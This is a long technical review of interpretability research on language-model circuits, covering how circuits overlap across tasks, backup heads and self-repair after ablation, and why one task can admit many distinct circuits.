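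In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched ten million prompts of ordinary text for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that matter together. They first checked their neuron-scoring method on the arithmetic tasks. On sums, the 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 addition neurons. On weekday questions, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 weekday neurons.

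Shilov and colleagues found a group of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 that adds numbers in ordinary text. In one passage, 40 of 43 active cases are at the border, and the model has to predict how many remain. Removing the group changed the model's prediction from "three" to "four". A different group, with 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21, helps with multiplication. But each run of the search assigned a neuron to only one group, so it could miss a neuron's second, unrelated role. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest allowing groups to overlap.

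## Overlapping circuits in unrelated tasks

The circuits for the name and colour tasks in GPT-2 share 78 per cent of their heads, and four arithmetic tasks in Llama-3.1-8B share a set of neurons. The tasks in each case are similar, so judging what the overlap means also requires knowing how much circuits overlap when tasks have little in common.

Li and Subramani measured this in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating expressions like "true and (false or true)", the name task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easier and a harder set of multiple-choice science questions.

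### Consistency, overlap and specificity

Patching components one at a time is slow in large models, so Li and Subramani estimated the effects with EAP-IG, a method that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. EAP-IG multiplies the difference between a component's activations on the clean and corrupt prompts by a gradient, which measures how much the answer's score responds to a small change in the activation. The gradient can be zero on one prompt even for an important component, so the method averages it over several points between the two prompts. Li and Subramani also used RelP, which calculates the gradient with different rules.

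For each of 1,000 prompts, they took the 10 per cent of components with the highest scores as that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, contains every component that appears in at least half of these. Its consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit that it covers:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

Li and Subramani call this quantity reuse, although it compares prompts within a single task.

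The overlap between tasks $A$ and $B$ is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either:

$$J(S_A,S_B)=\frac{|S_A\cap S_B|}{|S_A\cup S_B|}.$$

Finally, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that the model loses on task $A$ when the researcher ablates the circuit for task $B$. With $k$ tasks, the specificity gap of task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{B\ne A}\Delta_A^B .$$

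A gap near zero means that ablating a task's own circuit does no more harm than ablating another task's.

Suppose a model has eight components, and four prompts of task A give the circuits {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}. Components 1, 2 and 3 each appear in at least half of these, so the task's circuit is {1, 2, 3}. It covers all of two prompts' circuits and two thirds of the other two, so its consistency is 0.83. If the circuit for task B is {1, 2, 6} and the circuit for task C is {1, 7, 8}, then A overlaps with B by 2/4 = 0.5 and with C by 1/5 = 0.2.

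Suppose that accuracy on task A is normally 90 per cent, and that it falls to 20 per cent when we ablate A's circuit, 25 per cent when we ablate B's and 30 per cent when we ablate C's. The specificity gap is 70 − (65 + 60)/2 = 7.5 points. If ablating B's circuit and ablating C's had each lowered accuracy by only 5 points, the gap would have been 65, and A would clearly depend on something the other tasks don't.

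### Heads and blocks compared with neurons

The results depended far more on the size of the parts than on the method. The table gives the median consistency and the average specificity gap in percentage points.

| Parts | Method | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
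| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and blocks are consistent but hardly specific, and the reverse is true of circuits of neurons. The 5.4 points for RelP come almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points each.

Neurons may have low consistency because each one handles only some cases of a task. An addition neuron that is active only for certain remainders, for example, would matter for only some sums. Li and Subramani found something similar in the name task when they repeated the analysis on Gemma-2-2B with sparse autoencoder features. Zeroing the 256 features that recurred in at least half the prompts left accuracy at 100 per cent, but zeroing each prompt's most important features made the right name far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ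 from prompt to prompt. Across all six tasks, autoencoder features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

With EAP-IG, the head-and-block circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, whereas two random sets, each containing a tenth of a model's components, would overlap by only about 0.05. But Li and Subramani found an overlap of only 0.23 between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did, which is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from a single overlap figure.

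### Why unrelated circuits overlap

Circuits for unrelated tasks may overlap because every task needs the same general-purpose parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads). Li and Subramani suggest that such MLP blocks store facts or turn tokens into a more useful form, though they did not analyse the blocks themselves. One of the heads attends mostly to the marker at the beginning of the text. Another attends to the tokens that matter in each task: the digits in addition, the truth values in logic and the names in the name task. If this head passes on the same kind of information each time, it is reused, but its presence in two circuits is not evidence of anything specific to those two tasks.

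Treating whole MLP blocks as single components also produces overlap by itself. Gemma-2-2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuits typically contain about 22 of them. Two random sets of 22 blocks would share 18.6 on average, an overlap of 0.73. The overlaps in the two Gemma models ranged from 0.62 to 1, so the method's tendency to include most MLP blocks accounts for much of the overlap.

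The ablation test has a related weakness. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks. Zeroing them all probably ruins the model for any task, and once accuracy is close to zero, removing one circuit can't do much more harm than removing another. The specificity gap could then be near zero even if the tasks used the blocks in completely different ways. Results from smaller circuits support this concern. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1 per cent of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models.

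They also separated the components that two circuits shared from those that only one had, this time counting only components that appeared for every prompt. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. At least one task therefore has components specific to it, even at this level of detail.

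A third cause is that circuits can overlap without reuse, for example when two tasks use different neurons in the same MLP block. This seems common, since most circuits that share blocks share few neurons. The neuron circuits for the two sets of science questions overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56, but those for every other pair of tasks overlapped by at most 0.19.

This kind of sharing doesn't require superposition, although Li and Subramani connect the two. Each MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B has 8,192 neurons, so two tasks could use the same block but different neurons.

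### Arithmetic and language

A study of ten other tasks seems at first to contradict these results. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) tests whether five language models process language and arithmetic largely separately, as neuroscientists have found evidence that the human brain does. It uses EAP-IG to find the most important 2.5 per cent of connections for each task. The arithmetic tasks include sums like "2 * 1 + 3", in numerals or in words, and the language tasks include choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The keys on the cabinet". In another task, the model has to write out an arithmetic expression in words without calculating the answer.

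Kisako and colleagues then measured how faithful the circuit for task $B$ is on task $A$, patching the connections outside it from a corrupt prompt for $A$. If $m$ is the margin between the right answer and the corrupt prompt's answer, the score is the average over prompts of

$$\frac{m_{\text{circuit }B}-m_{\text{corrupt}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupt prompt. The table shows some of the scores for Qwen3-8B, with a row for each circuit and a column for each task.

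| Circuit found on | Sums in numerals | Sums in words | Writing out expressions | "Is" or "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in numerals | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Writing out expressions | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| "Is" or "are" | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The two circuits for sums are almost interchangeable despite their different vocabulary, and neither helps the model choose between "is" and "are". Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and linguistic circuits are largely separate. They also found little sharing between the circuits for finding the first term to calculate in "6 + 2 * 5" and for finding the head word of the innermost phrase in a sentence, where they had thought sharing most likely. The circuit for parsing expressions scored 0.14 on sentences, compared with 0.69 for the sentence circuit.

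The separation is less complete in the other direction. The circuit for "is" or "are" scores 0.24 on sums, which is 40 per cent of the arithmetic circuit's score. In Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding share is only about 5 per cent. The circuit for writing out expressions also does fairly well on sums, perhaps because it includes connections that writing out doesn't need. This transfer weakened when Kisako and colleagues used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85 on its own task.

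These findings are compatible with those of Li and Subramani. Kisako and colleagues compared connections rather than components, and two tasks can use the same blocks but connect them differently. Hanna and colleagues measured both kinds of overlap for the same circuits in GPT-2 Small. Every pair of tasks overlapped by at least about 0.25 in components, but often by only 0.05 to 0.15 in connections.

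The tests also treat general-purpose processing differently. When Li and Subramani zero an MLP block, they remove everything it does, including any processing that all tasks need. Kisako and colleagues leave the rest of the model running on a corrupt prompt of the same form, so processing that is the same for both prompts continues outside the circuit. A block that prepares tokens for every task would make circuits look unspecific in the first test but might not affect the second. The choice of tasks matters too, because half of Li and Subramani's tasks are in a multiple-choice format, while Kisako and colleagues chose theirs to contrast arithmetic with grammar and word meaning. Li and Subramani also found that most tasks are separate at the level of neurons, where the circuits are smaller relative to the model.

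Two circuits that share only a few connections may still share the most important ones. For example, the connection from the input to the first MLP block is often crucial. Kisako and colleagues say their results are consistent with "circuit polysemy", in which a small set of connections supports several tasks.

Moderate overlap is even harder to interpret. Hanna and colleagues compared naming a city's country with naming the category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds. The circuits for these tasks had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. The circuits for two tasks that involved choosing a larger number had a similar overlap, 0.64, but each worked well on the other's task. The category circuit probably did better than the country circuit because it is larger, and so more likely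 to contain the components needed for another task.

### Circuits found on a mixture of tasks

Even a circuit that works for two tasks may not contain a mechanism that both tasks use. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing prompts from two tasks and searching for a single circuit. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to add numbers in half the prompts. In the other half, it had to read a sentence like "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and name the object in one of the boxes. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits containing 5 per cent of the model's connections.

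| Prompts used in the search | Tested on addition | Tested on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's own circuit fails on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture does well on both. The search on the mixture had mostly combined parts of the two separate circuits. Rai and colleagues found that 28 per cent of the mixed circuit's connections were in both separate circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the box circuit and 2 per cent in neither. The result in the last row is therefore not enough to conclude that addition and remembering boxes use the same mechanism.

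This happens because the search averages each connection's score over all the prompts. A connection that is very important for half of them can outrank one that is slightly important for all of them. The faithfulness test doesn't penalise the extra connections.

Rai and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and task pair with EAP-IG, and no mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks. With a simpler version of the method, the effect did not appear in two of nine combinations. In one of these, the mixed circuit for addition and boxes scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on boxes.

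Researchers may also mix mechanisms unknowingly, because a model can handle prompts from the same task in different ways. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as the name task with two names and with three. Each variant's circuit worked for the other in only 43 pairs.

### What a claim of reuse needs

Before claiming that two tasks reuse the same components, researchers should show that the tasks' circuits overlap more than random sets of components would. The random sets should contain the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks as the circuits, since a method that tends to select MLP blocks can produce a large overlap by itself. Comparing circuits found from two halves of one task's prompts also helps, because it shows how much overlap to expect when the task is the same.

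The shared parts should also be specific, meaning that ablating them harms the two tasks more than unrelated ones. This condition is too strict for an operation that every task uses. The mover heads in GPT-2 also appear in the circuit for capitals, as expected if they copy words in many tasks. But if the shared parts are not specific, the overlap is not evidence that the two tasks share an algorithm that other tasks don't use.

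Neither condition shows that the parts do the same thing in both tasks. To show that, researchers have to move activations from one task to the other and check that the answer changes as predicted, or find equally direct evidence of what the parts do.

Most of this evidence comes from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), a study of how five models evaluate text. The tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two sentences mean the same thing and how favourable a review is. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two tasks shared about half or more of their components. This overlap was high but not complete, and circuits from two halves of the same task's prompts overlapped at least as much.

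They then zeroed the parts that a task's circuit used both for a rating from 1 to 5 and for an answer such as "Yes" or "No", and the models could no longer judge the texts. In four of the five models, accuracy on factual questions usually fell less than when the researchers zeroed a random set of as many heads and blocks. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78 to 48 per cent, whereas zeroing random sets lowered it to 20 per cent. The shared parts are therefore more specific to judging than random parts, but a loss of 30 points is still large. In Gemma-3-12B, however, accuracy on the same questions fell to 18 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for random sets.

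To test whether these parts represent a verdict in the same way for both formats, Feldhus and colleagues patched the parts' activations from a prompt that called for a high rating into a prompt whose answer was "No". If the representation is the same, the answer should become positive. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer became positive in at least 99 per cent of cases on four of the five datasets. In Llama-3.1-8B, it did so in no more than 25 per cent of cases on any dataset. In Gemma-3-27B, the rate was 97 per cent for sentence similarity but about 1 per cent for reviews.

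Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failed transfers to later components that turn the verdict into a word, though they accept that the shared parts may represent the verdict differently in each format. Each transfer was between two formats of the same judging task, so the successful ones are strong evidence that Qwen2.5-7B reuses these parts for both ratings and yes-or-no answers, but weaker evidence that it reuses them for judging both grammar and reviews.

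## Backup heads and interchangeable neuron groups

A language model can often keep doing a task after researchers remove the parts that normally do it. In GPT-2 Small, three mover heads copy the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues ablated all three, and to their surprise, the margin between the two names fell by only 5 per cent.

Wang and colleagues then searched again for heads that directly affect the output, and called eight of them backup heads. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like mover heads, two copied both names, and two attended mainly to the repeated name. The two backup heads in layer 9 cannot have reacted to the removal of the mover heads, because those are in layers 9 and 10 and removing a head only affects later layers. These two were still counted as backup heads because the search selected heads by their effect after the removal, not by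 how much that effect had grown.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the growth. They ablated each of the other heads twice, once in the intact model and once with the mover heads removed, and ranked the heads by

$$\text{growth}(u)=E(u\mid\text{movers removed})-E(u\mid\text{model intact}),$$

where $E$ is the size of the change in the model's output when head $u$ is ablated. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. The best method that used only the intact model managed 67 per cent. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was about 40 per cent, which is worse than chance. The backup heads therefore become important after the loss of the mover heads in particular, not after any damage of that size.

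Their results also show that single ablations can be very misleading. Removing the mover heads lowered the margin by 0.28 from its normal 2.57. Removing the mover and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

### Compensation across layers

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a larger model, Chinchilla 7B. Using 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", they ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In some examples, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the right answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the answer's lost score.

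To detect compensation, one has to distinguish two effects of a component. Its direct effect is what its own output adds to the answer's score. Its total effect is how much the score changes when one ablates the component and lets all later layers respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{score}-\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

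If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, then self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. Someone who relied on the ablation alone would credit the head with less than half its direct contribution.

Rushing and Nanda tested several model families on ordinary text and found self-repair in many late heads. The repair was usually incomplete, and even for the same head it varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

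Why models do this is unclear. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but Chinchilla 7B does it too and was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break components even without dropout, which would also favour robustness, though they call this conjecture. Training on a task can strengthen the effect. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one mover head grew steadily during further training on the name task, until an abrupt change.

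### Three explanations of survival

A behaviour could survive an ablation because the network contains a duplicate of the missing part, which would be redundancy. It could also have a structurally different route to the same answer, which would be degeneracy. Or the rest of the network may adjust in a way that limits the damage, without containing a second circuit for the task. Two questions separate these explanations:

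| Explanation | Can the compensating parts produce the behaviour without the missing part? | Do they work in the same way? |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | yes | yes |
| Different route | yes | no |
| General adjustment | no | – |

To answer the first question, researchers can check whether a circuit without the missing part is still faithful. Freezing the compensating parts at their normal output and seeing the behaviour fail isn't enough, because that would also happen with a general adjustment. To answer the second, they need to compare the operations directly, preferably on prompts where the two methods would give different results.

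### Adjustments without a second circuit

One well-understood adjustment involves the negative mover heads. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies the most important of these, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. When earlier layers predict a word that is already in the text, this head attends to that word and lowers its score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

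In the name task, the negative heads lower the score of the right name because the mover heads are predicting it. When the mover heads are removed, the negative heads lower that score less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the self-repair among later heads to this effect, which doesn't require another component to start predicting the right name. In an example adapted from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds 1 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, so the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. By the definition above, 0.7 has been repaired, although no other component has replaced the one removed.

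Some MLP neurons behave in the same way. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in the last layer often accounted for much of the repair, but different neurons did so on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 per cent of the tokens they examined.

Even the network's rescaling step can hide a loss. Before computing its output, the network divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number $S'$, which magnifies everything that remains. If nothing else responds, the change in the answer's score is

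$$\Delta\text{score}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{score}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose the score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score then falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although the scale changed by only 2 per cent. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but don't consider the figure precise. Rescaling can't explain much of the survival in the name task, because it multiplies the scores of both names, so a 2 per cent change in scale would add only 2 per cent to whatever margin remained between them.

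### Removing a signal by degrees

If a backup switches on only when the usual part fails, its contribution should stay flat as the usual signal weakens and then rise. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this in four models that had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to

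$$a(\lambda)=m-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta,$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between a neuron's activations on a statement and on its opposite, and $\Delta$ is the difference between them. At $\lambda=1$ the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it carries no information about the verdict, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite verdict.

The contributions of later parts mostly followed a straight line,

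$$E(\lambda)=b+\gamma\lambda.$$

Of the 81 neurons and other directions that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. They call parts with a negative slope counterweights because these parts oppose the core neurons even in the intact model. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has $b=-0.33$ and $\gamma=-0.73$ on true statements. It contributes −1.06 normally and −0.33 when the core signal is gone, so it counts less against the right answer but still doesn't support it.

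Ahmad and colleagues could test ten later heads in GPT-2 Small's name task, and seven followed such a line, all with negative slopes. Head 7 in layer 10 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. They conclude that the apparent backup occurs when opposition that was already present is released.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch, but it doesn't rule out a second circuit. A head with $b=0.1$ and $\gamma=-0.1$ would contribute nothing in the intact model and 0.1 once the signal is gone. Its response would be a straight line with a negative slope, but it would still be a working backup. McDougall and colleagues observed something like this in the backup heads, which had no large negative effect in the intact model but supported the right name after the ablation. The GPT-2 result is also somewhat fragile, since two of the seven heads no longer qualified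 when Ahmad and colleagues left out the intact model and refitted the lines.

The experiment also shows that a standard ablation can do more than remove a signal. Setting one mover head to its average output pushed its signal outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40 per cent of prompt pairs. In those cases, the ablation either made the original signal stronger than normal or pushed it past the value for the opposite answer.

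### Whether the backup heads are duplicates

The name task meets the first condition for a duplicate or a different route, at least on average. Wang and colleagues tested a simple circuit with the mover heads but no backup or negative heads, and its margin was within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56. The model without mover heads kept 95 per cent of its margin. If a 5 per cent error in the average margin is acceptable, the task therefore has at least two sufficient circuits, one with the mover heads and one without.

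Gong and colleagues showed that the backup heads preserve much of the margin in the second case. When they removed the mover heads and held the heads their method had selected at their normal outputs, the margin fell sharply. A negative head that merely stopped opposing the answer would also not rank highly by their measure, because its effect shrinks.

These circuits seem to differ mainly in which heads do the copying. Rushing and Nanda gave backup heads the input that mover heads normally receive, and the backup heads began to copy names. Backup heads also copy names on some ordinary text without any ablation. This suggests that an early head often completes the task before a later head with the same ability needs to act. Rushing and Nanda connect this to the more general hypothesis that each layer improves on the current guess at the next word. But they note that other components don't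 seem to compensate when induction heads are ablated, so the hypothesis can't apply to every kind of head.

The backup heads therefore look more like imperfect duplicates of the mover heads than a structurally different solution. The match is imperfect because some backup heads normally copy both names. Comparing the two types of head on the same inputs, across many kinds of prompt, would show how similar they are.

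### Scar, Simba and 4,096 subsets

Groups of neurons can also seem interchangeable. Cammarata's essay describes an experiment in which Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answers "Simba" when a group of 18 neurons is removed. The probability of "Scar" was 24 per cent with that group removed and 91 per cent with 18 random neurons removed. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary.

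Yavuz used three smaller models and two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model must identify Simba, then Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In this example, the answer flips if the model then prefers Simba to Scar. Twelve neurons have $2^{12}=4{,}096$ subsets, few enough to test them all.

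| Model | Questions | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Flipped by each of two disjoint subsets | Smallest flipping subset for *The Lion King* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 | 4 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 | 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 neurons |

Random groups of 12 neurons never flipped an answer. Disjoint flipping subsets, which share no neurons, were more frequent when the model was less confident. Yavuz found them for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a normal margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. This comparison is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results. Yavuz also identified the disjoint subsets from the margin alone, without checking what the model would write.

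Simple addition could explain the pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons shifts the margin by 1. If the margin is 2.5, any three neurons flip the answer, so there are many disjoint subsets. If it is 6.5, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven out of 12 overlap. The neurons and their connections are the same in both cases. Yavuz found that the effects of the real neurons were approximately additive, though the effect of a subset was usually somewhat smaller than the sum of its members' individual effects.

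Disjoint subsets are therefore weak evidence of degeneracy. They show that different sets of neurons can each carry enough of a signal for "Simba", but not that they compute it differently. They also don't show that the model has two circuits for "Scar". If either of two circuits could produce "Scar" alone, disturbing one should leave the answer in place, but disturbing either subset was enough to lose it. However, the patched activations raised the score of "Simba" as well as lowering that of "Scar", so they may have overridden a circuit that still worked.

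In a separate experiment, Yavuz showed that ablation can also make neurons look more relevant to a question than they are. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose the right capital from two options. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the answer margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. These activations hardly varied between questions, so later layers seem to need a roughly constant input from the neurons rather than information about a particular capital. The 27 per cent drop is therefore little help in explaining how the model finds the answer, although the effect is real.

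### A search that found no backup

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for a backup circuit and didn't find one. Their task depends on whether a sentence calls for a person or a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with one like "storm". In each of four models, they found a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

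They then removed that circuit's connections and searched the rest of the model again. The best new circuit in any model had a faithfulness of 0.0004. Even when they removed only the 20 most important connections, no new circuit scored above 0.06. Those 20 were unusually important, since removing other sets of 20 highly ranked connections left faithfulness at 0.58 or more.

These experiments therefore found no sign of the kind of backup that GPT-2 has for names. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that a backup spread over many more connections, or one that a different search objective would reveal, could still exist. The removals may also have disabled alternative circuits along with the original. The connection from the input to the first MLP block was among the most important in these models, so it was probably removed, and a second circuit might need it too. Keeping that connection and removing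 only the later parts of the circuit would be a fairer test.

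## Several circuits found for one task

Punzo and colleagues looked for a second circuit and found none, but other researchers have found dozens of circuits for a single task, some of which share almost no connections. These could be different mechanisms, or the same mechanism with different parts left out.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

In a very small network, researchers can test every possible circuit instead of searching for one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR. They found 85 circuits that each gave the right answer every time with the rest of the network removed.

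They then assigned a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in a circuit. An assignment was valid if the gate's values fitted the neuron's activations. The average circuit had 536 valid assignments.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. Many algorithms compute XOR. One computes "either input, but not both", for example, and another computes "the first without the second, or the second without the first". To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, then checked whether both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

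Méloux and colleagues call this non-identifiability, a statistical term for cases where the data cannot determine a model's parameters. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the number. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also reports many more equivalent circuits in wider networks, and only a weak link between uniqueness and training methods that encourage sparsity.

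These counts overstate the number of mechanisms. The 536 assignments all describe the same neurons, so they reflect uncertainty about what one circuit computes, not a second circuit. Some of the 85 circuits may also consist of a smaller working circuit plus parts that make no difference. For instance, the six-component toy network of Hadad and colleagues has 16 faithful circuits but only five minimal ones. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness* similarly found that trained networks had a single causal pathway but more redundant circuits on simpler tasks.

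### Searches that avoid earlier circuits

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately looked for circuits that differ. They worked mainly with GPT-2 Small, which has about 32,500 connections between its components, and with the name task. Their search gives each connection $e$ a trainable score $l_e$ and minimises

$$L=L_{\text{fidelity}}+\lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}}+\lambda_c L_{\text{complete}}+\lambda_o L_{\text{overlap}} .$$

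The first three terms favour circuits that do the task, are small, and leave the rest of the model unable to do it. The last term is new:

$$L_{\text{overlap}}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e).$$

Here $E$ is the set of all connections, $R$ is the set that an earlier search selected, and $\sigma$ turns a score into a number between 0 and 1. The penalty therefore rises when the search keeps a connection from an earlier circuit. In the final test, Chen and colleagues set every connection outside the circuit to zero and checked whether the right name still had a higher probability than the wrong one.

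Two circuits found this way had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both were right on every prompt. They shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty, two circuits from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5 per cent. On eight other sets of prompts, which tested grammar and Python documentation, the penalty produced pairs that overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent, with accuracies of at least 91 per cent.

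The two name circuits differ mostly in how they connect the components. They share 64 per cent of their components, but each uses around 70 per cent of the model's components, so even random sets of that size would overlap by about 54 per cent.

Chen and colleagues then ran 20 searches. The circuits averaged 929 connections and 99.6 per cent accuracy. All 20 shared just 11 connections, which Chen and colleagues regard as negligible. But 20 random circuits of that size would almost certainly share none, and the penalty discouraged sharing. The 11 connections alone also gave over 90 per cent accuracy. The 20 circuits therefore look more like one small working circuit with different additions than like 20 mechanisms.

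Chen and colleagues also argue that their circuits are all active in the intact model, unlike backup heads, which matter mainly after an ablation. But their removal test casts doubt on whether the circuits are independent. Removing the first of the two name circuits left over 90 per cent of the second one's connections in place, yet accuracy fell to 46 per cent, which is about chance. If the second circuit were an independent alternative, the model should still have done the task. This outcome was likely because the search favours circuits whose removal stops the model from doing the task. Other possible explanations are that the 96 shared connections were essential, or that the remaining connections interfered with the second circuit.

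### The three-edge core

Chen and colleagues reduced the 11 connections to three that still gave 86.7 per cent accuracy. The first runs from the input to the first MLP block, the second from that block to head 7 in layer 10, and the third from that head to the output.

This is the negative mover head that McDougall and colleagues studied, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The core supplies the information that the head passes on, but not the inputs that direct its attention. With those inputs at zero, the head should attend equally to every word. It would then lower John's score more than Mary's, because John appears twice and Mary only once. This is probably how three connections can do the task without any mover heads. In the intact model, however, the same head attends mostly to Mary and so lowers the score of the right answer. The core therefore shows a way of choosing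 the name that GPT-2 Small doesn't normally use.

When Chen and colleagues removed any one of the core's three connections from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8 per cent or more. Removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent, which is worse than guessing, so the model tended to rank the wrong name above the right one. The difference is puzzling because the three connections form a chain, and removing one already breaks it.

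The evidence that the model can do without the whole core is weaker. When Chen and colleagues barred all three connections from the search, it found no circuit with more than 80 per cent accuracy on the full task. It did find good circuits when all the prompts had the same word order, but the answer is then always the first name or always the second, depending on the order. A circuit can therefore produce the answer from position alone, without detecting which name is repeated, so these circuits may be performing an easier task.

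### A proof by counting

Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why one task can have so many circuits. Suppose four connections add 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the right answer's margin. The connections that add 1 and 4 contribute 5 in total, and so do those that add 2 and 3, although the two pairs have no connection in common. As the number of connections grows, the possible sets of connections eventually outnumber the totals that a test can distinguish, so some sets must have nearly the same effect. If the right answer is far enough ahead, the small differences between these sets don't change the prediction.

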